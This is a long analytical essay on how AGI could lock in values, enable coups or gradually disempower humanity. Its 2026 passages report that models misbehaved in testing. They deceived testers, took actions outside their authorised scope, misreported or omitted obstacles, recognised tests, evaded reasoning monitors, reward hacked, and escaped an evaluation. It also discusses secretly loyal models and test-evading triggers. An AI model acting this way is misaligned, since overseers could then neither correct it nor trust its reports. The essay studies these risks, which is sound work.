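
The argument is strongest for an institution that already dominates the world. Otherwise, another country could attack it or set an attractive example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

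MacAskill replies that one country could still bind itself to a constitution. This arrangement would last if the country came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of power. Rival countries might each keep a stable share if defence became much easier than attack. Past defensive advantages ended when attackers found ways round castles or trenches, but a future one could last if technology reached its limits and no new weapons appeared.

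Two countries could also sign a treaty and have AI systems enforce it in both. Each would align all its military and police AI with the treaty and examine the other's systems to confirm that they were aligned too. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill considers this possible in principle, once researchers can read an AGI's goals from its neural weights. Both countries would have a reason to sign, since war is expensive. Finnveden and colleagues add that such systems would let governments credibly make promises that they currently can't.

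Reading a system's weights would show what that system was going to do, but not whether the other country had a hidden factory making different systems, so the treaty would also need thorough inspections. A treaty that kept the peace for only a few decades might still be worth signing, but it would not settle anything for the long run.

### How precise alignment would have to be

Nobody yet knows how to give an AGI exactly the goal its makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge this, but think that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. Human-level AI would be enough, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. A dominant government would have no competitors to keep up with, and could spend years studying a single system before trusting it. The founders might also accept an AGI that only roughly shared their values, because they would otherwise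 have to rely on many generations of human successors. A rough match is less reassuring for everyone else, because any mistake in the goal would persist for as long as the goal stayed in place.

An AGI might also behave well in every test and badly afterwards. Testers could put copies of it through thousands of simulated crises, but they can't simulate everything. For example, an AGI might misbehave only when shown the two prime factors of a particular large number. It could easily check the factors by multiplying them, but finding them may be beyond every computer the testers have, in which case it would pass every test. "AGI and Lock-in" proposes extra supervision whenever something unprecedented comes up, and tools for reading the AGI's internal computations. The paper's estimate is that an institution willing to spend enough could more likely than not develop highly transparent AGI.

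Current models fall short in more ordinary ways. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests. It tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and it sometimes misreported what it had done. It was also better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to let a model push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. An AGI that enforced a constitution would have to do both while people tried to resist it.

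The UK's AI Security Institute had already found a related problem in GPT-6 Astra, the model on which GPT-6.1 was based. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that an action was out of scope, then took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Still, constitutions leave many questions unaddressed, and an enforcer that felt free to do anything they didn't explicitly forbid would have very wide powers.

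OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and reported on its safety tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes the report's main findings. The new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean developers are losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time.

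Other results are more encouraging. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measured how often models "reward hack", or get a high score without doing the assigned task. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest in the comparison, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even 0.8% is high for an institution that has to last. If an enforcer had one opportunity a year to betray the constitution and took it 0.8% of the time, it would more likely than not do so at least once within 87 years. This comparison is rough, because taking a shortcut in a test is a much smaller matter than betraying a constitution, and supervisors might catch either one.

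Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, another leading AI company, called most models of the time pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (posted as evhub, 2025). He said he would probably prefer the values Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection to those of a median human. But he remained very worried about future alignment, and he was writing before the incidents of 2026.

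In July of that year, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reports that the company also said the industry had not solved these problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, outside evaluators will now examine OpenAI's models, including Apollo Research, which will look at whether the models could covertly work against their developers' intentions.

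OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company relies heavily on confining its models during research and considers it responsible to train the most advanced ones without live internet access. OpenAI confines its models so that people can step in when something goes wrong. A constitutional AGI would reverse this arrangement by commanding the army and preventing people from stepping in.

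Finnveden and colleagues claim only that determined, well-funded builders could eventually succeed, and a year of failures in commercial models does not refute that. But a government that tried the four steps with today's models would fail at the first step.

### Preserving good values

The same methods could protect basic human rights as effectively as they could protect a tyranny. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. The institution could block all changes except those made through a few processes its founders approved, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. The AGI would then enforce those processes, and the people using them would decide what to change.

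MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have begun to shape the long-run future. Their liberal values have survived in recognisable form for over 250 years. If the United States is the first to build superintelligence, and the institutions that AGI then enforces are based on those values, the founders will have steered the long-run future in a direction they would have liked.

Most people are more confident in their own values than in whatever might replace them. A liberal might think it reckless to leave the future open to fascism, and a fascist might think the same about liberal democracy, so each has a reason to lock in their own values before the other can.

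Even good founders make mistakes that an effective enforcer would preserve. The American constitution of 1789 required the return of people who escaped from slavery. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends leaving the amendment procedure open, and an AGI could have done so while enforcing that clause. But amendments need the approval of three-quarters of the states, and before the Civil War the slave states had more than enough votes to block one.

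## A small group takes power with AI and keeps it

A government can make a constitution permanent only if it already has firm control. Advanced AI might also help a small group gain that control by doing work that rulers have always needed other people to do.

A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to surround the parliament, police to arrest the opposition and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this need for cooperation has long protected countries against coups, and that AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could fight, plan, hack and administer as well as people, whoever controlled the systems would need to persuade far fewer people.

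The Arab Spring uprisings, which began in late 2010, show how much it can matter when soldiers refuse to crush protests. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that some scholars think the armies of Egypt and Tunisia resisted calls for a brutal crackdown because they were relatively professional. Syria's security services, which were largely clan-based and highly loyal, rushed to defend the regime. A robot army that obeyed one man would probably act more like Syria's forces than Tunisia's.

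### Risk factors and safeguards

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three risk factors:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state might order that the army's new AI systems obey him personally, with no duty to the law or the courts.
- **Secret loyalty.** People inside an AI company might train its models to serve them while appearing to serve everyone. If the army and the civil service then adopted those models, the plotters would have agents throughout the state.
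- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government might have the use of AI far ahead of anyone else's, and could plan with it before others knew what it could do.

To reduce these risks, AI systems should obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Developers should protect their models against tampering by insiders as well as outsiders, and let auditors check them for hidden loyalties. Companies should disclose what their best systems can do and give several independent bodies access to those systems.

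Alignment in the narrow sense of making AI do what its operator wants would not help prevent such a takeover, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey someone plotting a coup. Finnveden and his co-authors instead want AI systems to follow rules that no single person can rewrite. This is harder to arrange because senior officials and executives would have to accept limits on their own power.

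### From ten years to permanent rule

A group that takes power in a coup might still hold it for only a few years. Its rule could become permanent through MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government uses each period of safe rule to secure another twice as long. In the first ten years, for example, a ruler might replace his human guards with machines and build a surveillance network. In the next twenty, he might extend his own life and disarm the countries that could still attack him.

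Making each period longer isn't enough, because the risk of losing power in each one also has to fall. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the chances of losing power in successive periods, the chance of never losing it is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

The ruler's chance of never falling stays above zero only if the risks shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the risk is 5% in the first period and halves in each one after that, the risks add up to 10%, and the ruler has about a 90% chance of never falling. But if each period is twice as long as the last, halving the risk means cutting the annual risk by three-quarters each time, so the ruler's defences would have to keep improving much faster than the threats against him.

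In the Forethought essay, MacAskill gives several reasons to think that rulers would at least start trying to make their power permanent. An intelligence explosion could make bioweapons widely available and produce extremely persuasive new ideologies, so a government would want surveillance for its own safety and perhaps everyone else's. It could then keep the surveillance system after the emergency ended. Longer lives would give rulers a selfish reason to keep power, since they would enjoy its benefits for centuries. Superintelligent advisers would also tell them that permanent rule was possible and how to achieve it.

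A group that at first wants only to stay in office might much later start making particular laws permanent. MacAskill therefore thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

### Whether rulers would try

Many rulers have tried to wipe out their opponents for good. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and Catharism had vanished from Europe by 1350. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and banned their Mass. Stalin's Great Terror killed around a million people between 1936 and 1938. Pol Pot abolished religion in Cambodia, then called for purges of his own party and army.

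These cases support MacAskill's point that the wish to entrench oneself is common, but they are much weaker evidence that entrenchment works. Mary's religious settlement ended soon after her death, and Pol Pot lost power within four years. The crusade against the Cathars had a more lasting result, although the papacy's power over Europe later declined. Destroying a movement can have permanent effects even if the people who destroy it don't stay in charge, so a short AI-backed dictatorship might do lasting damage by eliminating a tradition that nobody later revives.

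MacAskill also listed Hungary among the countries whose leaders had recently entrenched and extended their power. Viktor Orbán then lost the April 2026 election after sixteen years in office. According to *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (Corrales and Stokes, 2026), most presidents and prime ministers who erode democracy do leave office, usually because voters reject them or term limits bar them from running again. But these leaders still faced elections, which a group that took power with an AI army might not hold.

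### How long autocracies have lasted

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) examined 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. It defines a regime as the set of rules, often unwritten, that determines which group leaders come from and who influences their choices. One regime can therefore include several dictators. The median regime lasted 14 years, while individual leaders lasted about seven years on average before being removed.

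Military regimes and "personalist" ones, in which one man controls policy and appointments, had a median life of 8 years. A small group ruling through AI would look most like a personalist dictatorship, so its historical odds are worse than those of autocracies in general. Monarchies did best, collapsing at a rate of about 2% a year, but that is still nearly 30 times too high for a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years. A 50% chance of lasting a million years would require an annual risk of collapse of about one in 1.4 million.

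These figures depend on what counts as a new regime. Geddes and colleagues treat Iran under the Shahs as a single regime from 1925 to 1979. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) splits the same period at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. It counts smaller changes to the rules as the end of a regime, which makes regimes look even shorter-lived. For the same countries and years, it counts 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 280 autocratic regimes and 207 periods of democracy.

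Autocracy has lasted longer than particular autocrats. More than half of the autocratic regimes that fell after the Second World War gave way to another autocracy, and the median unbroken stretch without democracy was 23 or 28 years, depending on the measure of democracy. MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than whether a particular regime does, and a new dictator may share many of the old one's values. But even 28 years is very short compared with the future of humanity.

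### Which causes of collapse AI would weaken

Djuve and colleagues classified how more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies, ended. Coups of all kinds, counted together, were the most common type, followed by a broad category of changes directed by people inside the regime, such as turning a monarchy into a republic. Low income and weak growth raised the risk of collapse, and poverty was especially strongly linked to popular uprisings.

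Military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, but fewer than a tenth in the decade to 2012, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz. Over roughly the same period, the share who fell to revolts rose from 4% to 12%.

| Cause of collapse | Would loyal AI prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Popular uprising | Mostly, since machines would neither join a strike nor refuse to fire |
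| Military coup | Mostly, unless a plotter gained control of the AI forces |
| Death of the leader | Possibly, through longer life or a successor designed to share his aims |
| Economic crisis | Partly, because AI workers could pay for the regime even if its citizens were poor |
| Foreign invasion | Only if the regime were stronger than its rivals or easy to defend |
| Insiders change the rules | No, because loyal AI would carry out the change |

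AI has a mixed effect on coups. A plotter in an ordinary army has to win over other officers, any of whom could report him. If one set of passwords controlled an army of AI soldiers, a plotter inside the ruling group would need only the passwords. The argument that AI lets a few people seize power from a democracy also applies to seizing it from a dictator. A careful ruler could require several people to approve important orders, but he would then be sharing power with them.

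A ruler who replaced most of his supporters with AI would still have to worry about the few people he needed. *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types* (Kailitz and Stockemer, 2017) argues that monarchies and communist regimes outlast other autocracies because their elites would lose their own positions if the regime fell. Aristocrats, for example, have good reason to defend a king. Designers could build loyalty into AI systems without giving them a stake in the regime, as long as the designers knew how to do it and remained loyal themselves.

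AI might solve the succession problem that Caplan saw in communist regimes, but it would not by itself stop members of a national dictatorship from noticing that foreigners lived better. A world government would have no foreigners to envy or fear, which is why Caplan considers it the main route to lasting totalitarianism. There has never been a world government, so the collapse rates of past regimes are weak evidence of how long one would last.

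### A dominant country without a dictator

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. MacAskill expects that an intelligence explosion would leave one country, or an alliance, far more powerful than all the others. AI capabilities would be growing faster and faster, so a small lead could soon become decisive. The winner might keep its elections and courts, and its citizens might go on arguing about how to live. But it would face little outside pressure to change, and MacAskill thinks it would probably take steps to protect its position.

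Such a world need not be an existential catastrophe, because most of what humanity could achieve would still be possible, but it could be a trajectory change. Suppose the future is worth 100 if one alliance becomes dominant and 90 if its rival does, and the winner's influence lasts as long as civilisation. Raising the better alliance's chance of winning by ten percentage points would then add one point of expected value, as much as eliminating a 1% risk of extinction from a future worth 100. If the difference between the alliances had only a 20% chance of lasting, the gain would fall to 0.2 points.

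These numbers are invented, and the 10-point gap is the hardest part to defend. People in each alliance would probably say theirs was better. Defending the gap requires reasons to think it would still favour the same side after thousands of years of moral and political change. Without such reasons, which side wins could matter enormously, but nobody would know now which one to favour.

MacAskill thinks that people who become world dictators are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and that they might torture enemies for entertainment. A dictator also doesn't have to justify himself to critics, so he is less likely to notice his moral mistakes. Under a dictatorship, people with different moral views would lose the chance to make deals that gave each of them much of what they wanted. Preventing a permanent dictatorship is therefore very important,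 though it counts as a trajectory change only if the dictatorship would leave a fair amount of the future's value intact.

### Rivals, resistance and second thoughts

AI might spread too quickly for any group to stay ahead, because engineers change employers, researchers publish their methods and spies steal secrets. A group that took over one country would still face other governments, some with nuclear weapons and most with their own AI.

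However, the group might need its lead only briefly. If progress accelerates sharply, a country that is six months ahead could become strong enough to stop its rivals from catching up, for example by cutting off their supply of computer chips. If progress stays steady, the rivals would have time to respond. Much of this disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI will improve once it does most of the research. A regime that does not dominate the world might still survive behind strong defences, but it would determine only part of the world's future.

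Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for a small group to keep AI to itself. Journalists could use them to investigate a plot, and local governments could use them to defend their networks. But running models takes hardware, and a group that controlled the largest data centres could run far more copies and might also own the robots. Plotters could also download open models and remove their safeguards, so releasing weights makes exclusive access less likely but does not clearly reduce the risk of a coup.

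Citizens and officials could resist before AI replaced them. Replacing an army's soldiers with machines would take time, and until it was done, the people who build, approve and install the machines could refuse to proceed. Resistance would probably be most effective during this period, but the danger may also be hardest to see then. Each step could have an ordinary justification, such as keeping up with a foreign army, and if the machines were secretly built to obey the plotters, people would have nothing to object to until the plotters gave their orders.

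A dictator might also give up power later or reflect seriously on his values, as MacAskill accepts, so a world dictatorship would not settle the future with certainty. Someone who ruled for a very long time would have many chances to change his mind. If he had a 1% chance of giving up power in each century, his expected reign would be about 10,000 years, or 5% of the 200,000 that humanity might have left. To rule for most of that time, he would have to keep his own intentions from changing, as well as control everyone else.

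MacAskill replies that entering a dictatorship still makes permanent dictatorship much more likely, since many dictators would want to keep power. They might also stay because they fear what would happen to them if they left. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, 69% of personalist leaders who lost power went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed. Even when democracy followed, only 36% escaped these fates. A retired dictator with loyal robot guards might feel safer, but he would then keep much of his power. If he did hand everything over, it might go to people he had designed to agree with him.

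### Who controls frontier AI in 2026

A small number of companies own frontier AI, the most advanced systems. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The list leaves out Chinese developers and includes Nvidia, which mainly makes chips. Still, the White House could gather the heads of much of the industry in one meeting. No company has a monopoly, so someone plotting to take power from inside one would have to contend with the other companies' AI. A plotter in the government might be able to demand access to several companies' systems at once.

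The accord is voluntary and one page long, Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It describes four layers of protection. Companies agree to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent board members oversees the process. Companies already do much of their own testing, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method.

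An outside auditor could help against secret loyalties if it had full access and knew what to look for. The accord calls for companies to monitor the alignment of their models, but the only specific dangers it lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems. Apollo Research plans to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. That examination could miss a hidden loyalty that senior developers had put there themselves, because the model would be acting as those developers intended.

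In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before companies release them, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A company that wanted exclusive access to its best model could avoid this examination by not releasing it. The president has since created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report on AI's risks and opportunities due early in 2027. That may lead to stronger rules. For now, Trump describes the approach as self-policing, and the accord relies on the goodwill of a president and a few chief executives, who are among the people best placed to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

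## Humanity survives but AI systems hold control

A small group that takes power with AI can keep it only while the AI obeys. AI systems could also end up in control, with people still alive but no longer deciding much. In an abrupt takeover, systems with goals their developers never intended would behave well until they were able to seize power, then do so. They might let people live because killing them would achieve nothing, or because supporting them would take very few resources. Control could also pass to AI slowly, as companies, governments and ordinary people hand over one task after another because AI does the work better or more cheaply.

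Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe the slow route in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also can't run without people, so they have to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and his colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. If AI replaced human labour and thought, both protections would weaken. Strikes, for example, would put no pressure on anyone if nobody needed the workers.

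### Institutions that need fewer people

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. People mostly earn their spending money by working, so businesses compete to make what workers want. If AI did the work, the money would go elsewhere, and businesses would have less reason to make what former workers want. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving and arithmetic, and people moved on to more complicated work, but AI could do that work too.

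AI systems could end up in control without any company wanting that result. A firm that had people check every decision would lose business to faster rivals that didn't. Students would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make employers rely on AI even more.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. If people's wealth grew by 8% a year and the wealth that AI systems control grew by 10%, people would be more than 18 times as rich after 38 years, but the ratio of their wealth to the AI systems' wealth would have halved. After 380 years, the ratio would be about a thousandth of its starting value. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, though entertainment might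 still be cheap and plentiful.

Culture also depends on people. Ideologies that destroyed the communities that held them have tended to disappear with those communities. AI systems could keep such an ideology going by writing about it and recommending it to each other, even if few people believed it. An early example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared its conversations, journalists wrote about it, and developers trained later models on data that included this material. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

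Human culture might flourish under AI control but have little influence on the wider society. Similarly, many Indigenous artists in North America now use modern tools and digital media to make and share more elaborate traditional art than before, yet their cultures have little influence in the countries where they live.

States need ordinary people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and this has given those people leverage over them. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic governments and became democracies about two generations later. Governments funded by oil revenue have less need to respond to their citizens. The same might be true of a government funded by taxes from AI companies, and with AI police and soldiers it would also have less to fear from a revolt. Elections could continue, and politicians would still pass laws, but they might depend on AI to draft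 new laws and interpret existing ones.

### Why the loss might be permanent

Kulveit and his co-authors argue that if voters used the state to repair the economy, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would become dependent on the state just as it stopped needing them, including as a source of funding. Similarly, a government powerful enough to protect people from manipulative AI content would also have a great deal of power over what they read.

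Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could also use their money to shape government policy and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades with smoking. The resulting laws and attitudes would help them replace more people.

Societies have recovered from terrible governments and ideologies partly because these needed people to sustain them, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. If AI kept the economy and the army running, a society could fail to meet its people's needs indefinitely. Strikes, tax revolts, elections and uprisings would all lose force as AI took over this work. People might not notice until it was too late, because output would be rising and public services improving.

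Unlike an AI-enforced constitution, this arrangement would not have been designed to last. The competition that displaced people might later displace the AI-run institutions that replaced them. But people would not regain their influence, because the new institutions would not depend on people any more than the old ones did. Human powerlessness could therefore persist even if everything else about the world kept changing.

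Competition also makes it less clear that the outcome is avoidable. If every country has to automate or fall behind, restraint by one country only delays the outcome, and an outcome that would have happened anyway is not a trajectory change. Kulveit and colleagues think countries could still prevent it together, and suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and building AI delegates to represent people's interests. But they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

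### Whether owners and voters could keep control

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, thinks gradual disempowerment would leave some people very powerful. Most people might lose their influence, but to other people rather than to AI systems. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he points out that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, developers can add AI workers so easily that competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything above that. Owners could have AI systems invest for them, and their spending would still influence what the economy and culture produced. Presidents and chief executives could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and agree to change course.

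Davidson accepts that everyone could lose power even if developers solved the technical problem of alignment. He guesses this is a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth in a way that leads to extinction. Both numbers are personal guesses about different outcomes.

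Ownership may protect people less than Davidson expects. England's landed aristocrats were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs. Davidson answers that AI advisers would keep human investors competitive. But investors also need a state that enforces their property rights, especially if they live entirely on investments and can't earn back what they lose, as a worker can. The case for owners keeping control therefore depends on who controls the state.

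Replying to Davidson, Kulveit argues that formal power can become ceremonial. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how to spend them. The change was more violent than this comparison suggests, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him. Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship, but if it served the state as an institution, elected leaders might end up approving whatever it proposed. Davidson asks why those leaders wouldn't anticipate this and change the AI's goals.

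One of Kulveit's co-authors answers that leaders might foresee the loss of control and go ahead anyway. Someone might accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals would then feel pressure to make similar deals. Safe systems might also perform worse than risky ones, and competitors could then choose the risky ones even if they knew how to build safe ones. Davidson thinks agreement should be fairly easy because so few countries and companies lead in AI. Events in 2026 give his view limited support. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary global slowdown, but that President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed.

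Davidson also tries to build a better version of the argument. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models for customers. The firms sell AI that flatters people and plays down long-term risks, because customers prefer it. More and more people come to believe that AI systems have a right to pursue their own projects, even pointless ones, partly because this belief justifies what they are already doing. People who insist on truthful AI tend to start fewer AI companies, so they control less and less of the economy. The AI systems never try to take power, and the scenario only requires them to be slightly misaligned and stay that way.

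Davidson doubts that AI systems would stay imperfectly aligned. Millions of superintelligent systems, thinking more than a hundred times faster than people, would have years to work on alignment. They would probably either correct the remaining flaws or sabotage the work, and if they sabotaged it, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. He also thinks a slow problem leaves time to respond. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a process that people may mistake for progress, so time would help only if someone measured the right things and had the power to act on the results. However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that accounts of a gradual loss of control assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a financial crash or public anger over lost jobs might interrupt it while people still had enough leverage to change course.

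Davidson's remaining objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people. Humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might give them more of what they want than they could get for themselves. Handing over decisions is much less worrying if people can reverse the handover when they find they were wrong about the AI.

### What the figures from 2026 measure

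AI already does a large share of the work at Anthropic, one of the companies that build it. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On Anthropic's six-level scale, "leads" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had earlier reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May.

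Anthropic produced the 26% figure itself, using a Claude-based agent to sort the 15,000 tasks behind it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the industry's lack of a standard method for such measurements.

In November, the research organisation METR published the results of an 11-week investigation into Anthropic. It estimated that scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but this figure came from informal polls and interviews. METR found that people remained in control of the process, although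 it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

These findings are good evidence that AI can take over skilled work quickly, but much weaker evidence about who has power. Anthropic's managers still decide what Claude works on, and managers may gain more power over everyone else as AI does more of a company's work. The figures also come from a single AI developer, where staff know the technology unusually well. Courts, ministries and hospitals may be much slower to use it.

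Anthropic's figures on oversight are closer to the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which predicts that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to supervise closely. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors check their actions and flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people see about 50 of the most serious. Raj reports that the monitors blocked about one agent decision in 47,000. This low rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors miss much of their misbehavior. In either case, people already rely on AI to identify which of its actions need their attention.

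Economists also watch for a gap in employment between young workers in jobs that AI can do and those in other jobs. A widening gap could be an early sign that employers need fewer people, but it could also reflect a weak economy or a fall in hiring after a boom. Even if AI is the cause, young people who can't find work can still vote. Rising wages would not rule out gradual disempowerment either. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

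Measuring political power would require different evidence. The same paper suggests tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, how complicated legislation becomes and how much voting still affects results. If voters repeatedly chose a policy that AI-run agencies did not carry out, that would be a much more direct sign of disempowerment than any figure for lost jobs.

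### An AI civilisation that keeps growing

After an abrupt takeover, people would clearly have lost control, but the long-run effects are harder to judge. The AI systems would probably build a growing civilisation, so in Ord's terms the curve of value would not stop at the takeover, though its height could change a great deal. Therefore, as MacAskill argued against the washing-out objection, calling a takeover bad for the long run is a judgment about the quality of the future.

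A person who refuses to judge between civilisations might assume that any civilisation is as good as any other, on average. Preventing human extinction would then still have some long-run value, because another civilisation might never replace humanity's. But preventing an AI takeover would have almost no long-run value, because the AI civilisation would replace humanity's immediately. The remaining reason to prevent a takeover would be the harm to the people who lived through it.

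Forethought expects most readers of its essay to think that the AI civilisation would be worse, and there are reasons to agree. People would not have chosen its goals, which might be accidents of training. It could use the resources of whole galaxies for calculations that nobody would consider worthwhile. Bostrom uses the phrase "Disneyland with no children" for a civilisation that grows richer and more complex after consciousness has disappeared from it. The value of an AI civilisation also depends on whether AI systems can have lives that matter morally.

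Human control does not guarantee a good future. A sadistic dictator with total power might produce a worse world than an AI that had seized power but cared about people. The value of preventing an AI takeover therefore depends on what the AI would do and who would otherwise be in charge.

### When survivors have suffered an existential catastrophe

Suppose an AI takes over, leaves the Earth to humanity and keeps the rest of the universe for itself. People live comfortably for hundreds of millions of years, but can never leave. If most of the future's potential value lies in settling space, and the AI does nothing worthwhile there, almost all of it is lost. This would be an existential catastrophe even though nobody on Earth was suffering. The takeover would be much less bad, and might be a milder trajectory change, if it mainly matters that people on Earth live well.

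The slow route raises the same question. In the earlier example, people end up far richer than today but with only a tiny share of all wealth. Kulveit and his co-authors would still count this as an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct most of the world's resources to their own ends. They classify such a loss as existential in the title of their conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. That classification follows if value rises in proportion to the resources that people control and AI systems waste the rest. But if a small share is enough to give everyone an excellent life, and extra resources add little, most of the value could survive.

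Absolute disempowerment is easier to classify. People who can't afford food or energy, and can't change the system that denies them both, have little future left and may not live long. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz thinks humans probably wouldn't survive gradual disempowerment for long, so he probably wouldn't consider the comfortable version stable.

Many possibilities lie between these extremes. Suppose that a future under human control is worth 100 and one under AI control is worth 60, because the AI systems pursue some things that people would also value. Cutting the chance of permanent AI control by one percentage point would raise the future's expected value by 0.4. It would raise it by 1 if the AI-controlled future were worthless, and lower it if that future were worth more than 100. In the first case, AI control would be a large trajectory change rather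 than an existential catastrophe, because 60% of the value would remain.

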